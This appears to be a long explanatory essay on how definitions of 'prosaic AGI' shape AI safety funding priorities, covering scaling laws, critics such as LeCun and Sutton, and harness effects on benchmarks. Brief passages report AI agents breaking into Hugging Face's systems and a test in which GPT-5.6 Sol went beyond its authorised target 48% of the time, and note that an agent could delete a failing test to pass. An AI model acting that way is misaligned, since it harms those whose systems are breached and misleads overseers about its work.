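# What counts as prosaic AGI, and how the definition changes estimates of research priorities

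## What the term means and why planners put a probability on it

Prosaic AGI is artificial general intelligence (AGI) built from methods researchers already know, with no new idea about how intelligence works. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, coined the term in November 2016 to describe the possibility that the first machine able to do nearly all human intellectual work might be a bigger, better engineered version of the systems that companies already sell.

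People who plan AI safety research have to divide a limited number of researchers and a limited amount of money between experiments on today's models and theory that is supposed to hold for intelligent systems of any design. Their choice depends on how likely AGI is to resemble today's models, so they put a probability on it. The experiments look worthwhile if the resemblance is likely, but if AGI turns out to be something else, a lot of that work may be wasted and the theory looks better.

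In 2017, Daniel Dewey, who led technical AI safety work at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, was considering how much to support the theoretical program of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The program aimed at a complete, principled account of how an AI system should reason and make decisions. In *My current thoughts on MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" work*, Dewey (2017) put about 25% (with a question mark after it) on such an account ever applying productively to advanced AI. He wrote that a large portion of that 25% came from the possibility that advanced AI wouldn't look much like the AI of the time. His funding decision therefore depended heavily on how likely he thought that was, but he never gave it a separate probability.

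### AGI and alignment

If "AGI" and "prosaic" both change meaning, nobody can tell which of them changed an estimate. From here on, AGI therefore means a system that does almost every economically relevant cognitive task at least as well as any human, a definition taken from Cottier and Shah (2019), *Clarifying some key hypotheses in AI alignment*. "Any human" includes the best ones, so a system that matches the average accountant or programmer doesn't qualify. The definition excludes physical work.

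Cottier and Shah add that the system need not be an agent pursuing its own goals, and they admit that the boundary is fuzzy. Their wording is useful here because it describes the system's performance without specifying its components. Someone who lowers the required level of performance without changing their views about technology should usually give prosaic AGI a higher probability, because an easier target is reached sooner, which leaves less time for anyone to have a new idea.

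Alignment, again by Cottier and Shah's definition, is the problem of getting an AI system to reliably do, or at least try to do, what its overseer intends.

### What is inside a 2026 system

The products that companies now call agents have a trained model at the center and a good deal of ordinary software around it. *A name for the things that AI companies are building* describes them as a neural core that turns prompts into responses, alternating with a scaffold that turns those responses into new prompts.

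The neural core is usually a transformer, a type of neural network. Its input is text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each token is converted into a long list of numbers. These lists pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, a step called attention adds information from earlier positions in the text to each position, in proportions the network computes from the content. Another step then transforms each list separately. After the last layer, the network outputs a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The program picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the network again, producing all of the model's output one token at a time.

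The network's output depends on its weights, billions of adjustable numbers that start out random. Pretraining gives them useful values by having the network process an enormous amount of text and predict the next token at each point. The training program computes a penalty of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability the network gave to the token that actually came next. The penalty is about 1.39 when *p* = 0.25, about 0.69 when *p* = 0.5, and zero when *p* = 1. An algorithm then adjusts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the penalty. After trillions of tokens, the weights encode a lot of grammar, chemistry and Python, because all of these help predict the next token. The resulting network is very good at continuing text, but it is not yet an assistant and may well follow a question with more questions instead of an answer.

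Reinforcement learning changes the weights again, using a different signal. The model produces complete answers or complete attempts at a task, something scores them, and training makes the kind of output that scored well more likely. The scores can come from people who compare answers, or from a check that a computer can run by itself. This stage can matter more than sheer size. Richard Ngo (2026), in *What just happened?*, a history of alignment research by a former OpenAI researcher, quotes the company's own finding that its labelers preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on human feedback to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. (Parameters are, near enough, weights.)

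The scaffold, which software engineers tend to call a harness, is conventional code and is not trained. *A name for the things that AI companies are building* distinguishes a scaffold by its ability to feed the model's output back in as a new prompt without waiting for a person. A plain chatbot's program does not qualify, because it passes the user's message to the model, returns the answer, and then does nothing until the user types again.

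Tool use depends on that loop. A language model can only output text, but if the text follows an agreed format, the scaffold can treat it as a command, open a file or run a program, and paste the result into the next prompt. OpenAI's WebGPT project did this with a web browser in 2021. ChatGPT descends from WebGPT, and a researcher from that period described ChatGPT to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web".

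That leaves persistent memory, which is information a system stores outside its weights and reads again in later sessions. The weights normally don't change after training, so anything new the system needs later has to be saved in a file or database, and the scaffold has to put it back into a prompt. Persistent memory alone doesn't make a program a scaffold, since a program can add saved notes to a prompt and still stop after one answer.

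### One software bug, from request to fix

Suppose a developer reports that invoices dated 29 February crash the billing program, and asks an agent to fix it.

The scaffold builds the first prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools, the developer's message and a note saved to persistent memory a week earlier, which contains the command that runs this project's tests. The transformer processes the prompt and emits a request to search the code for the word "invoice". The request is sensible mostly because pretraining covered a lot of code and many complaints about date bugs. The scaffold recognizes the format, runs the search and appends the results. On the next pass, the model emits a request to open a particular file.

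The code in that file calculates a payment deadline one year ahead by adding 1 to the year. For 29 February 2028 this gives 29 February 2029, which doesn't exist, so the code crashes. The model outputs a corrected line, the scaffold writes it into the file, and the model then outputs a request to run the tests. One test fails because another function relied on the old behavior. After the error message is added to the prompt, the model outputs a second correction, and every test passes. Reinforcement learning helps explain this persistent editing and testing. Attempts that ended in passing tests scored well during training, so the steps that led to them became more likely. Finally, the model writes a summary for the developer and a line for the memory file about where the date arithmetic is. Next week's session will use the same weights and start with that line in its prompt.

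Even a job this small shows the alignment problem. The developer wanted working invoices, but the training signal measured whether tests passed, and one way to get rid of a failing test is to delete it.

### The three numbers in a simple priority model

To turn all this into a budget, a planner needs some inputs, and Gavin Leech's *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* (2020) lists three that recur in this debate: the probability that AGI will be prosaic, whether anyone can align a prosaic AGI, and the probability that agent foundations is the only way to real alignment. Agent foundations is theoretical research on goals, reasoning and agency, meant to hold whatever the system's design, and it includes the MIRI program that Dewey assessed. Leech was estimating how much university research outside the dedicated safety community helps with aligning AGI. He told readers to put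 in their own values before drawing conclusions, and said his model's average outputs "are not to be trusted".

The more likely prosaic AGI is, the more of today's experimental work planners can expect to still apply when AGI is built. To estimate the value of that work, a planner roughly multiplies the probability of prosaic AGI by how useful the work would be if AGI is prosaic.

Research on aligning prosaic AGI is useful only if prosaic AGI can be aligned. Opinion on whether it can has shifted and remains badly split. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that the researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso quit his safety job because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work and expects current strategies to be enough. It also reports that David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of AI-caused human extinction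 from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress in alignment. Dalrymple's figure doesn't directly measure whether prosaic AGI can be aligned, since the risk of extinction also depends on whether anyone builds such systems and what people do when things go wrong. Transformer's own view, as its headline says, is that alignment isn't solved. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) takes a position in between. It argues that more capable models have also been better aligned on several measures, including compliance with their written specifications, but that the improvement has not kept up with the rising stakes.

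Part of this disagreement comes from the word "can". Saying that someone could align a prosaic AGI given decades of work is a much weaker claim than saying that current methods will do it. Garriga-Alonso makes the stronger claim. Planners need to know which claim an estimate refers to, because only the stronger one is a reason to stop funding new research.

Another input is the probability that agent foundations is needed. Dewey gave MIRI's theory a 20% chance of significantly helping people build aligned systems if it reached maturity while little other alignment research took place. He expected other research to take place, though, and was more hopeful about training systems to reason from human examples and feedback. Allowing for such alternatives, he lowered his estimate to 10%, which he called the decision-relevant figure. He still wanted some of the work to continue, partly because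 few other funders would pay for it, and he thought MIRI was already about the right size. Dewey was estimating whether the theory would help, whereas Leech's input is the probability that it is the only thing that will. Someone could consistently give 60% to the first and 5% to the second.

Nate Soares of MIRI replied to Dewey with an analogy to the C programming language. In the early 1970s, its designers chose to mark the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length at the front. That small decision was still causing security holes decades later. Soares worries that AGI designers who lack the basic theory will make similar early choices without noticing. His argument could hold even if AGI resembles today's models.

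Cottier and Shah give two separate routes to foundational research. One is doubt that machine learning will scale to AGI, and the other is a belief that alignment takes deep insight into intelligence even if machine learning does scale. The need for agent foundations therefore can't be calculated by subtracting the probability of prosaic AGI from 100%. Ngo takes the second route. He thinks events have vindicated the prosaic picture, and he is excited about agent foundations as a way to align neural networks that people would otherwise build without understanding them.

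### Why the first number has no value yet

The probability of prosaic AGI is a forecast about technology only once somebody says which methods count as known, though it looks like the most straightforward of these inputs. Suppose AGI arrives as the bug-fixing agent above with a larger model and better memory. Someone who reserves "prosaic" for larger transformers would score that as a miss, and someone who includes the whole current recipe would score it as a hit, though both may have forecast the same machine with the same confidence.

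The sources differ in how strictly they use the term. Leech glosses prosaic AGI as getting there "by just scaling up black-box algorithms". Ngo calls the prosaic intuition vindicated because the field has come much closer to AGI without learning anything fundamentally new about intelligence, which is a far looser condition. A planner who used Ngo's confidence as the probability in Leech's model would be applying it to a narrower claim than the one Ngo made. Cottier and Shah remark that one might wonder how much change amounts to a paradigm shift, but say that the more important question is how relevant current machine learning safety work will be. They're probably right, but a planner who assigns a probability to prosaic AGI has already assumed an answer to the first question, usually without explaining it.

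Reading a product's code will show whether it has a scaffold, but deciding whether the product uses a new idea about intelligence takes judgment. People draw the line in three main places.

The narrow definition of prosaic AGI covers only a scaled-up transformer trained by next-token prediction. The middle definition also allows the additions that are now standard (reinforcement learning, tools, memory, scaffolding). The wide definition includes any AGI that needs no qualitatively new idea about intelligence, whatever its parts.

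## The narrow definition: larger transformers and nothing else

Under the narrow definition, an AGI counts as prosaic only if it is a transformer that learned by predicting the next token and differs from earlier models of that kind only in using more parameters, training text and computing power. The bug-fixing agent described above doesn't qualify, because its reinforcement learning, its scaffold and its memory file each rule it out. A chatbot trained on human feedback doesn't qualify either. A system that does qualify only continues text, so anyone who wants it to do a job has to write a document whose most likely continuation is the finished work.

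That sounds like an improbable route to AGI. It became a serious hypothesis because of some measurements from January 2020.

### The scaling laws

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers with anywhere from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters on web pages that Reddit users had linked to. They then measured each model's loss on text it hadn't seen. Loss is the next-token penalty from pretraining, −ln(*p*), averaged over many tokens. As long as the models had enough data, the loss followed a simple formula:

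*L*(*N*) = (*K* / *N*)^0.076

*N* is the number of parameters, excluding those that only encode tokens and positions. *K* is a constant of about 8.8 × 10¹³, whose value depends on how the text is split into tokens and has no deeper meaning. Each doubling of the parameters cuts the loss by about 5%, since 2^−0.076 is roughly 0.95.

For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the formula gives a loss of 2.30, which corresponds to a typical probability of 10% on the token that came next. With a hundred times as many parameters, the loss would be 1.62 and the typical probability 20%. The figures for the larger model are extrapolations well beyond the largest model trained in the study.

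Similar formulas held for the amounts of data and computation. The exponent for computation was only 0.050, so ten times the computation, used in the best way, lowered the loss by about 11%. Halving the loss would take about a million (2²⁰) times as much. The gains were small but steady. Kaplan and colleagues saw no bend in the trends over more than six orders of magnitude, so a company could estimate a larger model's loss before paying to train it.

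"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" reports that a network's shape had little effect on its loss. A model with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers. This helps the narrow definition, because otherwise researchers would have to decide whether each change in the number of layers still counted as "the same architecture".

The curve can't fall to zero, as its discoverers pointed out. Later researchers usually add a constant, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a monograph on the theory of deep learning, gives the general form as *L*(*C*) = *L*∞ + *A* × *C*^−α, where *C* can stand for parameters, data or computation, and *L*∞ is a floor that scaling can't remove. *Scaling Properties of Speech Language Models* (2024) explains the floor as the loss an ideal model would still have. Even a perfect reader can't know whether a writer will choose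 "big" or "large". The monograph also warns that slopes differ between experiments, and treats the law as a local description of data that may not hold everywhere.

### Loss is not ability

The formulas predict a model's average loss, which measures how badly it predicts text. AGI is about which tasks a system can do, and the formulas have no term for tasks. A 5% fall in average loss might come from better predictions about spelling, about chemistry or about a bit of everything.

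A model's loss can fall along a smooth curve even if the model can't do anything people would pay for. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) describes training small two-layer transformers to predict the next stop of a random walk on a random network of 8,000 points and 50,000 links. The data contained no language and no power law, yet the loss fell along power laws much like those for text.

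The step from lower loss to AGI depends on a further assumption, usually called the scaling hypothesis, that a model will acquire the abilities that make up general intelligence if its next-token loss keeps falling. The best reason to believe it is that some tokens are very hard to predict without understanding the subject. For example, the reliable way to predict the total at the bottom of an invoice is to add up the lines. In the September 2025 podcast episode *Richard Sutton*, Dwarkesh Patel put this argument to Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, saying that a model would have to represent the world to imitate trillions of tokens written about it. Sutton replied that such a model can predict what a person would say but not what will happen.

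There is some direct evidence that abilities follow scale. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, tmychow used Meta's text-only Llama 3 models, which range from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, to estimate how benchmark scores rise with pretraining computation. The trend predicted the scores of OpenAI's much larger GPT-4.5 quite well, and GPT-4.5 may even have scored above it. But this is a trend in benchmark scores, fitted to a handful of models from one company, and it covers a far narrower range than the loss curves do.

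### Why anyone would draw the line here

The narrow definition is easy to apply because it doesn't require anyone to decide what counts as a new idea about intelligence. A system qualifies if it is a transformer, its training minimizes only next-token loss, and no other software runs around the model. An engineer with access to the training code could check this in an afternoon.

The narrow definition also yields a forecast that can be proven wrong. The loss curve could flatten far above the floor, or loss could keep falling while performance on real tasks stalls. The second result counts as a failure only if someone names a model size in advance, because otherwise a proponent can always ask for a model ten times larger.

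The supply of text may set a limit first. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that a model eight times larger needs about five times the data to avoid a penalty. By the same rule, a model a hundred times larger needs about thirty times the data. The internet has not grown that much since companies started training on most of it.

### What four well-known critics are objecting to

Sceptics depend on the narrow definition as much as enthusiasts do, because "language models alone will not reach AGI" is a claim about it.

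Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* quotes Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who left Meta to found AMI Labs, denying in May 2025 that human-level AI will come "by just scaling up LLMs" (large language models). He objects to the training objective. Gamble's *AI for the Real World* describes his view that a system trained to predict sequences of discrete tokens doesn't come to understand the world. He wants models that predict what the world will be like after an action, because such models can be used for planning, as he explained in a lecture reported by Brown University (2026). His own design, JEPA, learns abstract representations instead of trying to predict every pixel, according to French Tech Journal. These arguments don't rule out using transformers as components or making models larger, but he thinks no amount of scale will make up for the wrong objective.

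LeCun's favorite evidence, the lack of domestic robots and fully self-driving cars, has limited bearing on AGI as defined here. According to Fortune (2026), he told a Davos audience that language is easy, and that nobody has these machines because current systems fail to deal with the physical world. But the definition taken from Cottier and Shah excludes physical work, so a system could meet it without being able to load a dishwasher. The lack of such machines matters only if the same weakness also ruins cognitive work, such as planning a year-long project, as LeCun believes it does.

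His wording has also become broader. In the April 2026 Brown lecture, he said the industry was counting on LLMs to reach human-level intelligence, and called this "complete BS". By then the industry was adding a great deal to its language models, so his criticism applies to much more than the narrow definition covers.

Sutton also objects to the training objective and to the fact that learning stops. He told Patel that next-token prediction isn't a goal, because predicting tokens doesn't influence them, and that without a goal there is no right thing to say. He also said that a language model isn't surprised by what happens next, since an unexpected event doesn't lead it to change. Patel replied that next-token prediction consists precisely of making a prediction and updating on the surprise. Patel is right about pretraining, where every bad guess changes the weights. Sutton's point is stronger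 for a model in use, whose weights stay the same after an unexpected reply from a user. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, an interview from 2026, Sutton put skilled use of language at "20 percent or a quarter of intelligence". He also called language models an amazing scientific breakthrough.

Sutton is famous for defending scaling. His 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson" argued that methods able to exploit more computation eventually beat methods that rely on human knowledge. People who build language models like to cite it. Sutton now says these models are both a positive and a negative example of the lesson, because they use enormous amounts of computation but depend on human writing, which is finite. His remedy is continual learning, which makes lasting changes to a model's weights based on what it encounters in use. Javed, his co-founder, thinks their algorithms for this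 would require training a new model from scratch.

Patel asked why learning from experience couldn't start from a language model. Sutton conceded that starting from human knowledge need not be bad, but said that in practice it always has been, because researchers get locked into it. This generalization from the field's history is considerably weaker than a claim that the approach can't work.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs SSI, comes closest to criticizing scaling itself. In November 2025 he told Patel, in *Ilya Sutskever*, that pretraining was one particular recipe for scaling, that companies liked it because it was a low-risk way to spend money, and that its data would run out. He didn't believe that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything, and said the field was back in an age of research.

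Sutskever thinks the most fundamental problem is that models generalize much worse than people. He compares them to a student who practices competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorizes every technique, as opposed to one who does well after 100 hours and will probably have the better career. The example applies to reinforcement learning as much as to pretraining, so he would have the same doubts under the middle definition as under the narrow one. He isn't criticizing the transformer itself. When Patel suggested that a network might struggle to learn whether a half-finished solution was going well, Sutskever called that a lack of faith in deep learning.

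Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, told Kantrowitz (2026), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI's Next Breakthroughs*, that AGI probably needs one or two more big breakthroughs, in areas such as continual learning, memory and long-term planning. He was sure that large foundation models, the broad pretrained models behind today's products, would be a key component, and said the only question was whether they would be the only one. He rejected LeCun's "dead end" view by name. He also said that scaling up, as he uses the phrase, involves innovation, so even if foundation models turned out to be the only component, the resulting AGI might not meet the narrow definition.

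By October 2026, Hassabis expected AGI within two to three years, down from the three to five he had given earlier that year, according to Mint's profile *Why AI’s deepest mind believes the world is about to change radically*. This change isn't evidence of growing support for scale alone. In April he still listed continual learning, memory and reasoning among the unsolved problems, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*, and he may simply expect people to solve them sooner.

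### GPT-4.5, GPT-5 and the experiment nobody finished

Until 2025, OpenAI's main releases looked like a test of the narrow hypothesis, because each numbered GPT used roughly a hundred times the computation of the one before. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ operations of pretraining to continue the pattern.

Epoch AI judged in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) that GPT-5's final training run very likely used less compute than GPT-4.5's. If experiments are included, GPT-5 probably used more.

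Epoch's explanation is mostly about cost. Most language models used to get about a hundred times more computation in pretraining than in post-training, which is everything done to the weights afterwards, including reinforcement learning. Around September 2024, researchers found ways to get better performance from more post-training, which produced the "reasoning models" that write out long chains of intermediate steps before answering. Epoch roughly estimates that the new techniques let a developer cut pretraining about tenfold and get the same performance, though it warns that this figure comes from limited data and varies with the benchmark. In its illustrative figures, GPT-4.5 cost $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train. With the new techniques, a developer could have made an equally good model by spending $20 million on pretraining and the same $2 million on post-training.

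OpenAI could in principle have applied the new techniques to GPT-4.5. Epoch thinks the company lacked the time, the computation for experiments and the training data while competitors were taking its customers. Josh You, an Epoch analyst, told *Transformer* he believes OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model and saw this as a disaster. GPT-4.5 was also expensive to use. Lockwood's *GPT 4.5* lists the model at $75 per million input tokens, fifteen times the price of GPT-4o.

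If tmychow is right, GPT-4.5 performed roughly in line with the pretraining trend, and it disappointed because another method had become a much cheaper way to get the same improvement. The trend that supports the narrow hypothesis therefore held in its largest public test, and people who took all this as proof that scaling was dead went further than the evidence does. The hypothesis itself, that enough pretraining produces AGI, remains untested, because nobody has trained a pure next-token model anywhere near the size at which supporters of the hypothesis would have to abandon it.

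Probably nobody will test the narrow hypothesis that larger transformers alone are enough for AGI. Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to return to larger training runs, but a run that mixes pretraining with reinforcement learning doesn't test that hypothesis, however large it is. If it succeeded, no one could tell whether pretraining alone would have been enough.

The narrow hypothesis is out of date as a forecast of what companies will build. A planner can give narrow prosaic AGI a probability close to zero without a view on whether a big enough transformer would have worked. The narrow definition also makes the sceptics' claim very easy to defend. If a language model with reinforcement learning and a good memory becomes an AGI in 2029, LeCun's statement from May 2025 will still be true, because nobody will have reached AGI by just scaling up LLMs.

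## The middle definition: transformers with reinforcement learning, tools, memory and scaffolding

The middle definition counts an AGI as prosaic if it is a transformer plus the additions that leading laboratories now routinely combine with it. In October 2026 the list of parts looks roughly like this:

- a transformer pretrained on next-token prediction
- reinforcement learning, both from human ratings and on tasks that a computer can check
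- extra computation while the system works on an answer
- tools, such as a search engine, a web browser or a place to run code
- persistent memory
- a scaffold

An AGI can lack some of these and still qualify, so a pure next-token model that reached AGI would also be prosaic under this definition. The bug-fixing agent, which fails the narrow definition on three counts, meets the middle one.

The best reason to use the middle definition is that systems that fit it already exist, so a funder can pay for an experiment on one and learn within months whether it worked. For example, in July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then built a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorized target. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without production safeguards, and that its successor,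 GPT-6 Astra, never did. A bare model that only continues text can't break into anything, so a research program limited to the narrow definition could not have studied this problem.

### Four drivers of progress

A popular explanation of recent AI progress credits four drivers: pretraining larger models, using reinforcement learning to teach them to reason, letting them think longer about each question, and building scaffolds so that they can carry out jobs with many steps. People who explain progress this way expect all four to keep working for some years, so they are in effect forecasting progress from the methods in the middle definition. Many of them think those methods could be enough for AGI.

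Thinking longer, usually called test-time compute, can mean writing out a long chain of steps, as reasoning models do, or attempting the same problem many times and having a program pick the most common answer. If a model is right in 40% of its attempts, and no single wrong answer appears in more than 20%, the most common answer over a hundred attempts will almost always be the right one.

The drivers also strengthen each other. Suppose a job takes 20 steps and one bad step ruins it. An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time will finish about 12% of such jobs (0.9²⁰). At 99% per step, it will finish about 82%. The same scaffold can therefore seem useless with one model and become valuable with a better one. Successful runs then provide training data for more reinforcement learning.

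The main doubt about this forecast concerns work that nobody can score quickly, such as deciding which research project is worth two years of effort. Reinforcement learning needs a score, and pretraining text contains few complete records of how people do such work. If progress on it stays slow, these systems could excel at well-defined tasks and still fall short of AGI.

In the GPT-4.5 episode, OpenAI shifted effort from pretraining to reinforcement learning. To someone using the narrow definition, this looks like a retreat from the prosaic AGI hypothesis. The middle definition includes both methods, so under it the shift only changes how the company divides its budget and gives no reason to lower the probability of prosaic AGI.

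### The neuro-scaffold proposal

In December 2025, *A name for the things that AI companies are building*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposed the word "neuro-scaffold" for a program that alternates between a neural core and a scaffold. The definition depends only on the software's design, not on what the system can do or whether it "really" reasons, so reading the code should more or less settle any dispute over whether a system qualifies.

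Today's reasoning and agentic models are probably neuro-scaffolds. Besides plain chatbots, the post excludes system prompts, customized chatbots and the "memory features" of 2025 because they lack the loop. It also excludes a traditional program with a human in place of the neural core, and a rule-based expert system that calls itself repeatedly, because that system contains no machine learning. Living tissue engineered and trained to serve as the neural core is an ambiguous case.

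The inclusion of reasoning models is questionable. A reasoning model can write a long chain of steps and then answer, all in response to a single prompt. If no software turns the output into a new prompt, the model doesn't seem to pass the post's own test.

Most of the commenters' objections were to the word. One complained that a scaffold is temporary, whereas the software around a model may be permanent. Another thought the grammar was wrong, because the scaffold isn't made of neural material. Others pointed to the existing terms "harness" and "AI agent". One predicted that the new word wouldn't catch on and said it failed to convey what matters, which is the loop and the connection to tools that act on the world. Another commenter made a more consequential suggestion, restating the definition as an integration that creates nontrivial capabilities beyond those of either component. That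 would bring back the arguments about capability that *A name for the things that AI companies are building* tries to avoid.

The proposal comes closest to a precise version of the middle definition, but the two differ. A chatbot trained on human feedback contains only standard parts, so it satisfies the middle definition, but without a loop it isn't a neuro-scaffold. Under the post's definition, the core can be any machine-learned generative model, so a system built around a future network with nothing in common with a transformer could be a neuro-scaffold and still fall outside the middle definition. Planners who want to know whether AGI will resemble today's systems need to specify the core as well as the loop.

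### One model under two harnesses

The best-known test of how much the software around the model contributes uses ARC-AGI-3, a set of small turn-based games that come without instructions. The player has to discover what the actions do and what counts as winning. People can solve all the games, and the score depends on how many actions a system needs compared with a human baseline.

In September 2026, on the day GPT-6 Astra launched, ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, published results for the model under two harnesses. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes the Standard harness as a minimal interface, the same for every company's models, that carries forward only the notes the model saves. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations (called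 compaction) so that the model can reuse earlier work.

The headline scores were 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter. They come from different reasoning settings, however, so the full set of results makes a fairer comparison:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
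| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

At the same reasoning-effort setting, changing the harness changes the model's score by about 36 to 80 points. The model scores higher with the Provider Adapter and effort set to "none" than with the Standard harness at maximum effort. The Provider Adapter runs were also cheaper at every setting.

OpenAI had already explained why this happens in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), which examined the older GPT-5.6 Sol, whose official score was 7.8%. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness dropped the oldest messages too. When OpenAI retained the reasoning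 and switched on compaction, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as many output tokens.

OpenAI had an obvious interest in that result, but ARC Prize's own runs with Astra support it. OpenAI also trains its models with their reasoning retained, so some of the gap comes from what a model loses when the harness discards reasoning it learned to rely on, rather than from ability that the Provider Adapter adds.

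According to The Decoder, ARC Prize responded in July that a standardized setup without provider-specific settings keeps comparisons fair. By September it had concluded that one harness measures how models compare under identical conditions, while the other measures how well a model does with its developer's own way of managing context. It now reports both. It still believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness. It also declined to call Astra an AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals and the real world is far messier.

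People mixed up the two kinds of score almost immediately. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* says that the outlet's own launch coverage compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, when the like-for-like figure for Astra was 62.7%. The mistake is still easy to make because ARC Prize's *Results* page lists 7.78% for GPT-5.6 and 99.95% for GPT-6 in the same column, and its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* says that scores may come from either harness.

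Both harnesses fall within the middle definition, because notes, retained reasoning and compaction are all routine. The same model at the same reasoning setting scored 54.8% with one harness and 99.9% with the other, so anyone who claims that "today's recipe" is or isn't enough for some task needs to specify the harness. The model also matters a great deal. With retained reasoning and compaction, GPT-5.6 Sol reached only 38.3%, while Astra scored above 96% at every setting, although on a different set of games.

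### Other comparisons of scaffolds

Most comparisons of one model under several scaffolds find smaller gaps than this, at least in programming. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on 642 software tasks, each under three scaffolds. One scaffold offered a single command-line tool, and the other two added special tools for reading, searching and editing files. Depending on the scaffold, GLM-5.3 solved 95.6% to 96.6% of the tasks, Kimi K3 96.0% to 97.7%, and Inkling 84.1% to 91.6%. The choice of scaffold accounted for 0.3% of the variation in success, the choice of model for 2.7%, and differences between tasks for 32%.

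Those percentages probably understate how much a scaffold can help, because two of the models solved nearly everything under every scaffold and had little room to improve. The scaffold had a clearer effect on token use. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task under one scaffold and 2.6 million under another. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* reports a more extreme version of this pattern, in which tokens per solved task differed by up to fortyfold while success rates differed by no more than 8 points.

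METR (2026), an organization that measures what AI agents can do, tested whether its simple scaffolds were holding models back. It compared models by time horizon, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. METR found no significant advantage for Claude Code or Codex, the commercial scaffolds that Anthropic and OpenAI have tuned for their own models. When it resampled its data, Claude Opus 4.5 did better with Claude Code than with METR's basic loop in 50.7% of the samples, and GPT-5 did better with Codex than with METR's scaffold in only 14.5%. METR suggests that companies design these products for a person who keeps checking in. GPT-5 in Codex ended many runs by offering further help, although no user was present.

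Some gaps outside ARC-AGI-3 are very large, though. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites a drop from 68% to 34% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and from 46% to 12% for GPT-5, when evaluators replaced the SWE-Agent scaffold with a generalist one. It also warns that different teams built the public harnesses with different budgets, so nobody can tell which component produced the difference.

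Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, tried to control for this. GAIA consists of questions that require web searches, file reading and several steps of reasoning. Starace tested five models with a plain loop and with two scaffolds that separate planning from action. On the harder questions, the best scaffold for Claude Opus 4.7 beat the worst by 28 points. That gap excludes runs affected by a software defect, and counting them as failures reduces it to 14. The plain loop also had a different set of tools, so the way a scaffold organizes the work may explain only part of either gap.

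Starace had predicted that more capable models would depend less on their scaffolds, but the results went against this. The 2026 survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* seems to support the prediction, since scores for GPT-4o range from 23.2% to 38.8% across harnesses and those for Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 only from 73.2% to 77.6%. But the second range combines two models, and the scores come from various sources. Nobody can yet say whether scaffolds will matter less as models improve.

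The scaffold can change which model looks best. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how similarly different scaffolds rank the same models. The agreement score was 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard, where agents reproduce the results of scientific papers, but only 0.151 on OnlineMind2Web, a web-browsing benchmark. The second estimate is very uncertain, with a plausible range of 0.004 to 0.577.

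These results make it hard to say how much of a system's ability belongs to the model. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) followed Claude Opus 4.6 through CORE-Bench under two scaffolds. In Claude Code, the model took 41% of its answers from text printed by a paper's unmodified code and 3% from looking at a finished figure. In the other scaffold, the shares were 21% and 31%. The study concludes that the effects of model and scaffold "are not cleanly separable". This favors the middle definition, because a forecast about the model alone is about something these benchmarks can't measure separately.

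### Where the list stops

A list of parts describes today's systems well, but it doesn't settle whether a system with a new part is still prosaic. A careful list from early 2024 would probably have left out large-scale reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, which became standard within about a year. If the list grows whenever laboratories adopt something, nearly any AGI will count as prosaic soon after it appears. Freezing the list on a stated day avoids that, but a small addition might then disqualify a system that everyone recognizes as essentially the same kind. The neuro-scaffold post recommends dropping the word once it no longer fits the technology, but a planner who has already assigned a 70% probability to prosaic AGI can't do that.

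It is hard to say where the definition stops when it comes to memory. The line the bug-fixing agent saves about the date arithmetic is clearly persistent memory, which is on the list.

Notes can improve performance much more than this. Agno, an agent software vendor, had GPT-5.6 write down what it learned from public ARC-AGI-3 games, then gave the notes to the smaller Gemini 3.7 Flash. The smaller model's score rose from 37.33 to 96.42. This was the vendor's own test, and good notes on a game may be little different from a walkthrough. But if the result is right, a system can improve enormously through text files, with its weights fixed and using only components that the middle definition includes.

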